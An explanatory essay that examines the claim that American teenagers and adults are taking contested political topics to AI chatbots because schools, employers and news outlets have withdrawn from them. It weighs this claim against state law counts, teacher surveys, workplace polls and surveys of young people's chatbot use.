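# When Contested Discussion Moves from Schools, Workplaces and Media to AI

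## The claim that contested discussion is moving to AI

A contested topic is a political, moral or social question on which informed people openly disagree, such as abortion, immigration or how schools should treat transgender students. Most people encounter these questions around others, whether in a classroom, at work, through a news outlet or on a social platform. In the United States, some of these settings have become less open to such discussion. Legislatures have restricted what teachers may raise, some employers have asked staff to keep politics out of the office, and some news outlets have closed the pages where readers argued. Some now claim that people, especially teenagers, are taking divisive subjects to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to this claim, chatbots are becoming the default venue for these subjects, the place people go first because other places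 have closed or feel unsafe.

Some divisive questions fall outside the definition. Diana Hess, an education researcher who has studied political discussion in high schools, told the education magazine Kappan that an issue is settled when there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted, and open while it is still a matter of live controversy. She also separated policy questions from questions that observation or experiment can answer, such as whether the climate is changing. A law that keeps arguments about carbon taxes out of a classroom therefore removes a contested topic, but a law that keeps out climate science does not, even though people argue about both.

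The claim is a chain of four links, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Human venues withdraw. A school, employer or outlet stops hosting discussion of a topic, because a law or rule requires it or because the people in charge prefer it. Self-censorship, in which people avoid a topic without any order to do so, can have the same result.
2. People still want to discuss the topic.
3. They take it to a chatbot, when they could have gone to a friend, a parent or a group chat, or let the matter drop.
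4. The chatbot's role and effects change as a result. It goes from one source among several to the main one, so any political lean or habit of flattery in its answers matters more than it did.

Evidence for one link does little to support the others. A count of state laws can help establish whether schools have withdrawn from contested discussion, but it doesn't show what students did afterwards. A survey can show that teenagers talk to chatbots about politics without showing that this withdrawal led them to do so. The desire to keep talking is the easiest link to take for granted, and it may be weak. A student who dreaded the unit on immigration may feel only relief when it is dropped from the syllabus.

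### How the claim reached print

Sparks (2026) gave a clear version of the claim in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, published in March 2026 in Education Week, a news outlet for American educators. The article was mainly about an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users. Sparks also reported that twenty-five states had passed laws barring or limiting classroom discussion of potentially divisive topics, and that many teachers had changed lessons or skipped subjects to stay out of trouble. She wrote that this "can make teens see AI as a safer outlet". She credited the point to a "recent" brief on AI use from the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, but didn't give the brief's title or date.

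The word "That" in the passage presents the state laws and the teachers' caution as a cause, and the APA as the authority for the effect.

The American Psychological Association publication closest in wording to this claim is the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which a panel of fifteen outside experts prepared with the association's staff. The panel wrote that some young people and other vulnerable groups may rely on chatbots and wellness apps as their "only private or psychologically safe outlet" when they face stigma, have few trusted adults within reach, or live in difficult or unsafe homes. The surrounding text concerns barriers to mental health care, including shame, cost and mistrust of the health system. The panel does not mention laws that limit classroom discussion. It also says only that this reliance may occur, and does not estimate how many young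 people it affects.

Another candidate is an APA blog post for parents, which MindSite News' *Your Teen Is Probably Going to Turn to AI for Advice* summarised. There the clinical psychologist Joshua Goodman said a chatbot appeals to a teenager because it is "not going to punish you, ground you". The reasons in that account concern parents, embarrassment and the fear of being judged, not school policy. If either text is the brief that Sparks had in mind, then she made the link between state laws and chatbots herself, and the APA supports only the observation that some teenagers find a chatbot safer than the people around them.

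Her inference is still a reasonable guess for some topics. If a teacher may not discuss gender identity, a student who is questioning their own has one fewer trusted adult to talk to. The subject is personal for that student as well as politically contested, so the panel's reasoning about stigma and missing adults applies fairly well. It applies poorly to tariffs or border policy, because a teenager who shares an opinion on those usually isn't revealing anything private.

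Desmond Patton, a professor of psychiatry who studies young people and technology, gave a milder version of the claim to the parenting site Scary Mommy. He doubted that teenagers had stopped wanting human connection, and thought adults should attend to "where young people feel safe enough to be honest". His account is one of self-censorship and does not depend on legal or classroom restrictions, since a teenager can feel unsafe even where every subject is permitted. A change in the law would therefore do little to test it.

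### Displacement, and what looks like it

Displacement occurs when discussion moves to AI because a school, workplace or media outlet has stopped hosting it. Three other things can also increase chatbot use or reduce classroom discussion.

One alternative explanation is growth that would have happened without the laws. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 in a national survey had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Laws on classroom discussion hardly affect that use. Anyone who finds more chatbot conversations about race or immigration in a state with a new law has to subtract this kind of general growth before attributing the rest to the law.

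AI use can also add to human discussion without replacing it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the journal paper from the same survey, found that respondents who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for it as those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). One would expect the reverse if chatbots mostly replaced people. This is weak evidence, since young people in distress probably look for help everywhere at once, and mental health is a different matter from politics. It does show that a teenager who talks to a chatbot has not necessarily stopped talking to adults.

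The remaining possibility is that a venue withdraws and the discussion does not resume elsewhere. This loss is easy to overlook because it leaves no record. Chatbot companies can count conversations, and researchers can survey people about them, but nobody can count the arguments that students would have had in a civics class that dropped the topic.

Suppose a school holds 30 discussions of immigration a term, and the number falls to 10 after a new state law. Over the same period, its students' chatbot conversations about immigration rise from 10 a term to 14. At most 4 of the 20 missing discussions moved to chatbots, and if students didn't hold the rest anywhere else, at least 16 were lost. A reporter could truthfully write that chatbot conversations about immigration jumped 40% after the law. Readers would then think the school discussions had moved to chatbots, when in that case at least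 four-fifths of the missing ones had stopped.

The figure of "at most 4" assumes that the original 10 chatbot conversations would have continued. If 3 of them would have ended for unrelated reasons, as many as 7 could have moved. The example also counts a classroom discussion and a chatbot conversation equally, which gives the chatbot conversation too much weight. Twenty-five students may hear one another's views in one classroom discussion, while a chatbot conversation usually involves one person.

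Even the 4 cannot go to the law's account without a comparison group. The right one would be a school, or better a large number of schools, with students of similar age, similar local politics and similar access to chatbots, in a state that passed no such law and where classroom discussion of immigration held steady. Researchers would count chatbot conversations there over the same terms. Suppose these rose from 10 to 13. Then three of the four extra conversations at the first school would probably have happened regardless, and the law gets credit for one:

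(14 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 1

The estimated effect of the law would be zero if the comparison school had also reached 14, and four if it had stayed at 10. The subtraction is valid only if the numbers at both schools would have changed by the same amount without the law, so researchers look for several earlier terms in which they moved together. The comparison also accounts for events that affect both schools, such as an election or a wave of deportations, which would lead students in both states to use their chatbots more. Without a second school, the whole rise would look like an effect of the law.

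The starting figure of 30 is probably too high for a real school. Discussion of controversial public issues was uncommon in classrooms years before the current laws, as *Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues* noted from earlier research. Teachers worried that they didn't know enough, that they would lose control of a heated room and that parents would complain, and state tests pressed them to cover content. A law can't displace much discussion in a school that had little to begin with.

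### What people get from talking to one another

How much this shift matters depends on what schools, workplaces and media provided. Political scientists have paid most attention to cross-cutting exposure, or hearing views that oppose one's own, especially from people one knows. In *Hearing the Other Side*, Mutz (2006) studied where Americans hear such views and what happens when they do. Americans seldom hear them. According to figures from the book reproduced on the blog Overcoming Bias, 34% of Americans talked regularly with someone they believed disagreed with them politically, and only 23% could recall a political conversation with a person who disagreed. Of the twelve nations compared, Americans were the most likely to see their regular conversation partners as partisans of their own side.

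Such conversations teach people the reasons behind positions they reject. Most people can give more arguments for their own side than for the other, and Mutz found that those with more exposure to opposing views could give more of the opposing reasons and were more tolerant of groups they disliked. She also found that the people who heard the other side most took less part in politics. She suggested that good arguments on both sides leave people ambivalent, and that people with friends in both camps keep quiet to stay on good terms with them. In *Reflections On Hearing The Other Side, In Theory And In Practice*, a later reply to a symposium on her book, Mutz still found it hard to see how the benefits of exposure would reach the committed advocates who do most of the participating. Losing a human venue therefore has no single obvious effect on democratic life, since it could leave citizens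 both less informed about their opponents and more willing to campaign against them.

Diana Mutz and Jeffery Mondak (2006), in *The Workplace as a Context for Cross-Cutting Political Discourse*, used national surveys to compare the settings in which Americans talk politics, and found that conversations across political lines were most common at work. They attribute this to people having little say over who their coworkers are, whereas they choose their friends and spouses and, to some extent, their neighbourhoods and churches. An employer who discourages political talk may therefore close off the setting where people were most likely to discuss politics with someone who disagreed with them.

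In an earlier study, Mutz and Paul Martin found that the news exposed people to far more dissimilar views than their conversation partners did. Readers had difficulty screening out opposing views in the news, and they had less desire to because disagreement from a newspaper is impersonal. The study predates personalised feeds, which have made screening much easier. It is still relevant to chatbots because it suggests that people may tolerate disagreement from an impersonal source that they would avoid from a neighbour.

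The main work on schools is a large study of high school classes that combined surveys, observation and interviews. It followed about a thousand students in 21 schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin between 2005 and 2009. In *The Political Classroom*, Hess and Paula McAvoy draw on the study to describe what good discussion looks like. They want students to deliberate on questions of the form "How should we live together?", but acknowledge that this is difficult because teachers owe students a nonpartisan education and must also prepare them for a highly partisan political world. They call this tension the political education paradox.

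The study distinguished classes with the best discussion practice from ordinary discussion classes and lectures. According to a summary by Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open inquiry in universities, teachers in the best classes taught a habit of open-mindedness by giving students repeated practice in civil argument. Teaching Channel, a training site for teachers, adds that students in high-quality discussions enjoyed the class more, took an interest in what their peers said, understood the issues better and did not demonise difference. Because these results depend on skilled teachers, students lose less when a law silences a mediocre discussion.

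Newer evidence points to the same conclusion, with the same limits. *Probing issues relevant to students boosts civic engagement* (Danelski, 2026) describes a survey of Chicago public school students. Those who investigated and discussed community issues in class were more likely to consider other people's points of view and more interested in voting. Part of the difference may arise because teenagers who already care about civic life seek out such classes or remember them better.

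### How a chatbot differs from a room

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training steers its replies toward those that people rate as helpful. When a user writes a message, the model processes the conversation so far and produces a reply piece by piece. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* described the result as predictive power that strings text together into humanlike conversation. A chatbot can lay out the case for and against a wealth tax at any hour and at whatever length the user likes, without becoming impatient.

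When a student speaks in class, classmates may laugh, a teacher may form an opinion, and a parent may hear about it by evening. The student can share a clumsy or unpopular thought with a chatbot without these social risks, because nobody is listening in the ordinary sense. However, the American Psychological Association panel warned that users may feel they have more privacy with an AI than with a person, even while the company records what they disclose. It also warned that these records could be breached or used for commercial profiling.

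Students also learn from listening to a classroom discussion. When one student defends a border wall, the other twenty-four hear the defence whether or not they want to. A chatbot conversation has no classmates to learn from it, and the user, who picks the subject and frames the question, hears the opposing case only by asking for it or if the makers have designed the system to offer it.

On Mutz's account of why exposure to opposing views discourages participation, having no audience could even be an advantage. Someone who gets the other side's arguments from a chatbot has no friendship to protect by staying quiet, and so might learn the arguments and still campaign. But hearing them from a colleague also shows a person that someone they know believes them. A person can read a fair summary of the case against abortion without learning that the colleague who covered their shift last week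 agrees with it.

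## What schools, employers and media have stopped discussing

Most of the evidence that American schools, employers and media have withdrawn from contested topics is about schools, because legislatures leave a written record and several organisations have surveyed teachers repeatedly since 2022. There is less evidence on employers, and the evidence on news outlets is mostly individual cases.

### What the state laws forbid

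In September 2020 President Donald Trump signed an executive order banning certain kinds of diversity training in federal agencies. Republican state legislators drew on it for school bills from January 2021, according to Schwartz (2021) in *Map*, a tracker that Education Week updated until July 2026. Many of the bills reused the order's list of "divisive concepts". In *Instruction About Social and Political Topics in K–12 Public Schools*, a RAND report published in March 2025, Woo, Diliberti and colleagues give as examples the ideas that "the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist" and that people should feel "discomfort, guilt, or anguish" because of their race or sex.

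A second group of laws followed Florida's Parental Rights in Education Act of 2022, which opponents call the "Don't Say Gay" law. The original act banned classroom instruction on sexual orientation or gender identity from kindergarten through third grade. Florida later extended the ban to older students.

Texas's 2021 law comes close to regulating contested topics in general, whereas the other state laws mostly concern race, sex and gender. In Texas, schools may not compel a teacher to discuss a "widely debated and currently controversial" issue of public policy, and a teacher who chooses to discuss one must do so objectively and without political bias. Woo and colleagues class gun policy, abortion, climate change and election integrity as topics that the state restrictions do not explicitly cover, so in most states with these laws, a civics teacher who drops a debate on gun control is going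 further than the law requires.

Many teachers restrict discussion more than the law requires because they can't tell what it prohibits. Education Week's *A Teacher's Guide to Navigating Classroom Censorship Laws*, an October 2026 opinion article by the education professor Lora Bartlett, describes an Iowa history teacher who asked his superintendent how to teach the Civil War lawfully. The superintendent was "not really sure if you can teach that slavery was wrong", a question on which informed people do not disagree. The teacher went ahead with his lessons, a local politician attacked him online, and he resigned because of the harassment that followed.

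Most of the laws on divisive concepts remain on the books, as Schwartz noted in the tracker's last update, but courts and settlements have limited a few. A federal judge struck down New Hampshire's law in May 2024. Another temporarily blocked Iowa's restrictions on LGBTQ topics in December 2023, but an appeals court set that order aside in August 2024 and sent the case back. Florida's restriction, the best known in the country, still permits a good deal of discussion, even if teachers believe otherwise. The state settled a lawsuit in March 2024 by accepting that its ban covers only instruction. Students there can ask about LGBTQ people and teachers can answer, according to *LGBTQ Curricular Laws* (2026), a set of maps from Movement Advancement Project, which opposes such laws.

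### Why the counts differ

Published counts of states with restrictions range from 14 to 25, partly because they were made at different times. Chalkbeat's *Chilling effect* reported that 14 states had restrictions when RAND surveyed teachers early in 2022. The number had reached 17 by that spring, 18 by January 2023 and 20 a year later. It was still 20 at the end of 2024, though Louisiana had joined the list and New Hampshire had dropped off after the court ruling.

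The remaining differences between the counts come from what each one includes. Schwartz counted 21 states that had restricted teaching about critical race theory, racism or sexism by June 2026, through legislation or other means. Public News Service (2024) reported more than 40 laws in 22 states, covering race, gender, history and "queer identities". The Movement Advancement Project counts 19 states, but it includes only laws on LGBTQ topics. Five of the 19 require schools to notify parents of such lessons and let them opt their children out, or in, but don't restrict what teachers may say. In a few of the other states, the laws date from the 1990s and apply to sex education.

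Counting laws on universities can also raise a total. PEN America, a free-expression organisation, covered schools and colleges together in its earlier reports, according to its *America's Censored Campuses 2025*. It has tracked 24 laws since 2021 that restrict college teaching, seven of them passed in 2025, according to its *With a Wave of New Bills in 2025*.

Sparks's figure of twenty-five states is higher than any of these. Combining RAND's list from late 2024 with the Movement Advancement Project's also gives 25, because the second adds Arizona, New Hampshire, Ohio, West Virginia and Wyoming. The match may be a coincidence. The combined total reaches 25 only if parental notification rules count, since they are the only laws the Project lists for Arizona, New Hampshire and Wyoming.

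### How many teachers hold back

The most widely quoted figure is that 65% of teachers had decided on their own to limit discussion of political and social issues in class. It comes from a RAND survey of 1,439 teachers in January and February 2023, reported in *Teachers Censor Themselves on Socio-Political Issues, Even Without Restrictive State Laws* (Najarro, 2024). The share was 55% among teachers under no state or local restriction and more than 80% among those under a local restriction, according to *Policies restricting teaching of controversial topics impact educators*, a summary by California's school boards association (CSBA). Local restrictions include written district policy and informal guidance from a principal.

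RAND's *Seven Takeaways on How Teachers Are Reacting to Restrictions* (2024) reports that 63% of teachers under a state restriction alone limited discussion, only eight points more than teachers under no restriction. A local restriction is associated with a difference of at least 25 points. Nervousness may explain some of this difference, since a teacher who is already nervous is more likely to hear a principal's remark as an order. But the pattern also fits RAND's finding that only three in ten teachers in states with restrictions knew the restrictions existed. Woo told Najarro that teachers don't expect state leaders to walk into their classrooms, but they can picture the principal doing so.

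Teachers' most common reason for avoiding political and social discussions was doubt that school or district leaders would support them if parents complained. They also feared upsetting parents. Where local restrictions applied, teachers avoided these discussions because they feared losing their job or licence, according to Axios' *Restrictions prompt teachers to avoid political and social discussions* (2024). Teachers under no restriction often cited a lack of guidance.

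Punishment is rare. RAND found that about 5% of districts had disciplined any educator for breaking a state or local policy. Education Week's *What Educators Think About Classroom Controversy, in Charts* (2024) found that the vast majority of surveyed teachers who discussed divisive topics had faced little or no retaliation. Rare punishments can still frighten many people who hear about them, and some of RAND's respondents said they knew of teachers elsewhere who had been disciplined.

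RAND's researchers suspect that state laws have also affected teachers in places without them. Their main evidence is the 55% figure, along with the roughly 40% who limited discussion even in very liberal communities with no restrictions. This is plausible, but many teachers avoided controversial issues long before 2021, and some of that 55% would probably have given the same answer in 2015. RAND's question also doesn't distinguish teachers who cut short one argument about an election from those who stopped discussing current events altogether.

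Change over time is better evidence that the laws matter. Nationally, about a quarter of teachers said in spring 2022 that limits on race or gender topics influenced their teaching, and the share was the same in spring 2023. But it grew in states with restrictions, particularly Florida and Arkansas, according to CSBA's *Most teachers report limitations on race- or gender-related topics negatively affect students*. This is what one would expect if the laws had some effect of their own.

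Avoidance can also have nothing to do with fear. In July 2024 Education Week's research centre asked 423 teachers whether they planned to talk about the presidential election in class, and 58% said no. *Why Most Teachers Won't Be Talking About the Election in Their Classrooms* (Stanford, 2024) reports their reasons. Of those who said no, 53% considered the election entirely unrelated to their subject, 22% mentioned possible complaints from parents, and 19% doubted that their students could discuss it respectfully. Only 5% cited a school or district rule, or about 3% of all the teachers surveyed. Teachers who don't discuss the election because it is unrelated to their subject, such as chemistry, have not withdrawn from contested discussion.

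### Which topics teachers still raise

In RAND's next, more specific survey, in January and February 2024, Woo and colleagues asked 1,479 public school teachers how often they had addressed, or expected to address, each of ten topics that school year. The table gives the share who had addressed each topic, or expected to, at least once. The gap is how many percentage points lower that share was in states with restrictions than elsewhere.

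| Topic | All teachers | Secondary social studies teachers | Gap between states | Still significant after controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social and emotional learning | 90% | 88% | 6 | Yes |
| Stories or histories about people of colour | 80% | 99% | None significant | – |
| Racial inequality | 69% | 90% | 12 | No |
| Climate change | 53% | 70% | 10 | No |
| Gender identity and expression | 43% | 54% | 23 | Yes |
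| Religion | 41% | 90% | None significant | – |
| Stories or histories about LGBTQ people | 37% | 51% | 24 | Yes |
| Election integrity | 34% | 73% | None significant | – |
| Gun control or gun rights | 30% | 78% | None significant | – |
| Pro-life or pro-choice positions | 16% | 50% | 6 | No |

The national figures for guns and abortion are low partly because the survey included elementary teachers. Only 4% of them addressed positions on abortion, and few people would want more to. Among secondary social studies teachers, whose classes are the natural place for such arguments, half addressed abortion and nearly four in five addressed gun policy, though these percentages are rough because the sample included only 83 such teachers. Still, these topics do not come up often. Few teachers raised any topic weekly except social and emotional learning, which covers skills such as managing feelings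 and getting along with others. Of the 30% of all teachers who addressed guns, most did so once or a few times a year.

The last column matters most for the claim about state laws. States with restrictions differ from other states in many ways, so the researchers used a regression to control for a range of teacher, school and community characteristics. After that adjustment, the gaps on racial inequality, climate change and abortion were no longer statistically significant, but those on gender identity, LGBTQ people, and social and emotional learning were. The gap on social and emotional learning is small, and a small gap can appear by chance when ten topics are tested with no correction for multiple comparisons. The gaps on gender identity and LGBTQ people, at 23 and 24 points, are very unlikely to be due to chance.

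So the laws are most clearly associated with gender and sexuality, where Sparks's inference is also most plausible. On guns and election integrity, there was no significant difference for a law to explain, even before the adjustment.

The laws may not have caused the gaps that remain. Only six of the 20 states explicitly prohibited instruction on gender identity or sexual orientation at the time, and in an initial analysis teachers in those six gave answers much like those in the other restricting states. Woo and colleagues take this pattern as stronger evidence that restrictions influence teachers, perhaps whatever their content. But if the controls didn't fully capture the political climate, that climate could equally explain both the laws and the teachers' caution. The researchers also acknowledge that teachers were partly predicting their own behaviour, and that "addressing" a topic might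 mean a structured debate or a passing remark. The country's two largest teachers' unions, which represent many of the people surveyed, funded the work.

### Surveys since 2024

Later surveys show no consistent trend. EdChoice, an organisation that promotes school choice, and the polling firm Morning Consult have asked teachers whether they had decided on their own to limit discussion of political and social issues. In their *Teachers and K-12 Education* (2025), 43% said yes in March 2025, down six points from April 2024. EdChoice's *School Year Off to Rocky Start in New Teacher Survey* (2025) reports 56% for September 2025. Each poll included about a thousand teachers, so the 13-point rise is too large to be sampling noise alone, and no wave of new state laws explains it. The September interviews began ten days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when employers were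 dismissing people over political remarks, and that may have made teachers more careful for a time.

In the same September poll, 40% of teachers said political pressure had led them to change some of their curriculum or class discussion, with similar results in private and public schools. State restrictions mainly target public schools, so this too suggests that much of the pressure comes from elsewhere. Private school teachers felt the most pressure from parents. Public school teachers named administrators, the federal government and the state in nearly equal numbers. EdSurge's *How Much Freedom Do Teachers Have in the Classroom in 2025* (2025) describes districts that seemed willing to do more than the Trump administration's order on diversity programmes required.

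Formal pressure on teachers to avoid discussing race has eased. Educators for Excellence, a teachers' advocacy group, surveyed more than 2,000 public school teachers for *Teachers Hold Onto the Promise of Equal Opportunity Amid Disruption* (2026). Thirteen percent said someone in their school community had told them to limit discussion of race, racism or the history of underrepresented groups, down from 25% in 2024. Among teachers of colour, the share fell from 46% to 14%. Another 17% of all teachers had limited such discussion without being told to, so self-censorship on race is now more common than orders to avoid it.

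Civics teachers seem more worried than most. *A Third of Civics Teachers Have Changed Lessons* (Schwartz, 2026) reports on a survey by the civics education group iCivics of nearly 2,200 educators who use its resources. Of these, 35% had changed or removed lessons because of the climate in their school or community, almost six in ten feared a backlash, and 20% had experienced one. Almost half of those in states where legislatures had attempted restrictions said the climate affected their teaching, compared with 32% in states without a major legislative push. The states with attempted restrictions include Wisconsin, where the governor vetoed the bill, so an argument over a law may be enough to make teachers cautious.

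The Zinn Education Project's *Freedom to Teach and Learn Report* (2026) collects accounts from more than 610 educators in at least 43 states. The Project supplies history lessons and campaigns against teaching restrictions, and a 2021 Missouri bill would have banned its materials by name (Education Week, 2021). The educators who responded probably share its concerns. Their accounts help explain how teachers come to drop a lesson, but they don't show how common this is across the profession.

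### The case for limits in schools

Supporters of the laws say they prevent indoctrination, give families more knowledge of and control over what their children learn, and return teachers' attention to reading and mathematics (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Walking on Eggshells*). Legislators also argued that schools dwelt too much on the worst parts of American history and made white children feel guilty about their race. The argument about parents has some force even for people who value open discussion, because students must attend school and teachers grade them, which makes a teacher's opinions harder to walk away from than a relative's.

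In the March 2025 poll by EdChoice and Morning Consult, 29% of teachers called the laws limiting instruction necessary because schools had focused too much on divisive topics. Another 21% called them unnecessary because schools weren't really focused on such topics, and 40% called them bad. RAND found less support. About 20% of teachers and principals favoured legal limits, and 54% opposed them. Only 3% of teachers thought limits on their instruction had helped students learn.

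Teachers' choices are also fairly close to what the public wants. In polls cited by Woo and colleagues, most American adults want students to learn about racial inequality at every level. Fewer want elementary schools to cover LGBTQ topics, guns or abortion, though majorities support teaching these in high school. A second-grade teacher who avoids discussing abortion is following a widely shared view of what suits seven-year-olds, so it makes little sense to count that as a loss to public debate.

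### Employers and workers

Private employers in the United States can restrict political talk much more than most workers assume. The First Amendment limits the government, so it does not protect a private company's employees from discipline for what they say, at work or outside it. *Employers Must Have Strong Speech Policies in a Divided America* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by three lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that advises employers, describes the exceptions. Some states protect employees' political expression or off-duty conduct. The federal National Labor Relations Act protects speech about working conditions, even where there is no union. An employer can therefore usually forbid arguments about abortion in the break room, but not complaints about pay. A conversation about raising the minimum wage might or might not be protected.

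The lawyers were writing two weeks after Kirk was shot dead at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. By then, news organisations had reported a wave of dismissals over social media posts about the killing. The television channel MSNBC dropped the political analyst Matthew Dowd within a day of his on-air comments. Most of the reported cases concerned public posts, often on people's own accounts, rather than conversations with colleagues. The cases are evidence that people can lose their jobs over political speech, but they don't show whether the dismissals made people discuss politics less at work.

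Employers have practical reasons for caution. The Seyfarth Shaw lawyers point out that political arguments can cause strife, distract people from work and drive staff away. A company may face a boycott or a discrimination claim if it ignores an employee's offensive post, or a lawsuit from the employee if it fires them. The lawyers' advice allows for training in how to handle difficult conversations as well as for a policy that such conversations should not take place at work.

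Many workers would accept the stricter policy. In Monster's *Navigating Politics in the Workplace*, based on a July 2025 poll of more than 900 American workers, 60% said people should avoid political discussion at work entirely, 68% were not comfortable with it, and 59% thought such discussion could harm their careers. A rule against political talk might be a relief to the 45% who had felt pressure to reveal their political beliefs.

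Monster is a job site with a commercial interest in workplace discontent, and its article ends with an invitation to find a job where work stays "politics-free". Its note on methods describes questions about misleading job descriptions and honesty in applications, but doesn't mention politics. The poll still shows that discomfort is a poor measure of how many workers avoid political talk. Sixty-seven percent had discussed politics with colleagues and 68% were uncomfortable doing so, which means at least 35% must have done it despite their discomfort. Mutz and Mondak's finding that work brings people into contact with opposing views may well still hold.

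### News outlets and platforms

Several news organisations closed their comment sections long before people could take those arguments to a chatbot. NPR, the American public radio network, closed the comments on its website in August 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. It said that 19,400 people, about 0.06% of the site's visitors, had written the 491,000 comments it received that July, and that much of the conversation had already moved to social media.

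Opinion pages have shrunk more recently. In 2022 Gannett, which owns USA Today and a large chain of local papers, advised its regional editors to cut back on editorials and syndicated columns because its research showed that readers did not want newspapers telling them what to think. Mutz and Martin's evidence suggests that local opinion pages exposed people to views they would not have sought out, so readers who lose these pages lose one source of such views.

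Other withdrawals have been brief. In early 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads from accounts that a user didn't follow. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2025 that the recommendations would return. ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show in September 2025 over remarks about the response to Kirk's killing, and put it back on the air six days later. A researcher who counted only announcements of withdrawal would miss that both were reversed.

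### The missing baseline

Almost none of this evidence measures how much discussion took place before. RAND first asked teachers about its ten topics in 2024, when 20 states already had restrictions. EdChoice's published comparisons on self-imposed limits go back only to April 2024. In spring 2021, RAND found that three-quarters of teachers engaged in anti-bias education to at least some extent, but teaching against prejudice is different from holding a classroom debate about immigration.

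The closest earlier measurement is a survey that PBS reported, apparently from the school year after the 2016 election. It found that 55% of teachers had not avoided controversial current events with their students, while 28% had avoided national politics. In autumn 2022, after the first wave of laws, Education Week (2022) found that 32% of teachers had avoided potentially controversial topics. The 28% and 32% figures suggest that little changed, but the two questions covered different topics, and neither survey recorded how often the remaining teachers held a discussion.

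In the 2022 survey, 56 percent of teachers said they had not raised or discussed any politically controversial topic with their students. Many of these teachers teach young children, or subjects such as mathematics where such topics seldom arise. There is no comparable figure for workplaces or news outlets from before or after 2021.

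## Surveys of teenagers and adults who use AI

Surveys can show how many people now bring contested topics to chatbots, but not whether that discussion moved there from schools, workplaces and media, because hardly anyone measured how much of it those institutions hosted before they withdrew. For teenagers, even estimating current use takes some guesswork, because the main national surveys include questions about news, schoolwork, health and feelings but none about politics. At least one survey of adults has included direct questions about politics.

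### What teenagers say they use chatbots for

The best sample of teenagers comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, February 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. The researchers surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 online between 25 September and 9 October 2025, using a panel that a polling firm recruits at random. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. Of these teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. The researchers asked the users, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and listed eight purposes. The table gives five of them, as shares of all teenagers and not only of users.

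| Purpose | All teens | Black | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 57% | 61% | 61% | 52% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Getting news | 19% | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 21% | 13% | 8% |

A teenager who had asked a chatbot whether abortion should be legal could reasonably have said yes to any of the first four, and one who had only asked for football scores could have said yes to getting news. The survey therefore shows only that at most 64% of teenagers had discussed a contested topic with a chatbot by autumn 2025. The true share could be far lower. Because the question uses the word "ever", it also counts teenagers who had one conversation the same as those who talk to a chatbot every night.

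Nearly half of all teenagers (48%) had used a chatbot to research a topic for school, and some of those topics may have been contested. When a teacher assigns an essay on gun control and a student asks ChatGPT for the arguments, the conversation takes place because the school raised the subject. If the school drops the essay, the student may never have that conversation. Schools' withdrawal from contested topics could therefore reduce some teenagers' discussion of them with chatbots, whereas displacement would increase it.

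Black teenagers were about twice as likely as White teenagers to have got news from a chatbot, and more than twice as likely to have sought emotional support from one. Parents' attitudes may be part of the reason, since 65% of Black parents were comfortable with their teenager getting news this way, compared with about half of Hispanic and White parents. Boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates. McClain and colleagues report differences by household income only for schoolwork. One in five teenagers in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

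Teenagers may also have under-reported private conversations. The researchers reached them through their parents, 58% of whom objected to their child seeking emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 24% who objected to their child using one for news. About half of parents (51%) thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

### Whom children would ask first

In *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, came close to asking whether chatbots are a default venue. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The question began, "If given the choice, who would you ask or chat with first", and covered four matters.

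| Matter | Trusted adult | Friend | AI chatbot | Someone else | No one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 32% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Health or body | 73% | 8% | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| Schoolwork | 58% | 15% | 23% | 1% | 2% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

For all four, far more children would go to a trusted adult than to a chatbot. A headline such as Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (2026) doesn't convey this. The survey also doesn't support "increasingly", because it was the first in its series.

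Older children are more likely to turn to a chatbot first. Among those aged 16 and 17, 38% would ask one first about schoolwork and 19% about their health, compared with 14% and 9% of those aged 9 to 12. Among children who use AI every day, 27% would ask a chatbot first about their health. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first to talk about their feelings, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever feel lonely. This fits the American Psychological Association panel's concern about young people with few trusted adults, although Common Sense Media cautions that heavy AI use could cause loneliness as well as result from it.

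Many more children have talked to AI about their feelings than would turn to it first. Among children who use AI, 37% had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems, or about 32% of all children surveyed. That share of AI users was 49% in households earning under $50,000 and 28% in those earning $100,000 or more, but the shares who would go to a chatbot first were 7% and 4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Black children were the most likely of any racial group to say they would go first to a trusted adult about their feelings, at 68%, even though Black teenagers in the Pew sample were the most likely to have sought emotional support from a chatbot. Having used a chatbot for something personal is therefore weak evidence that it has replaced anyone.

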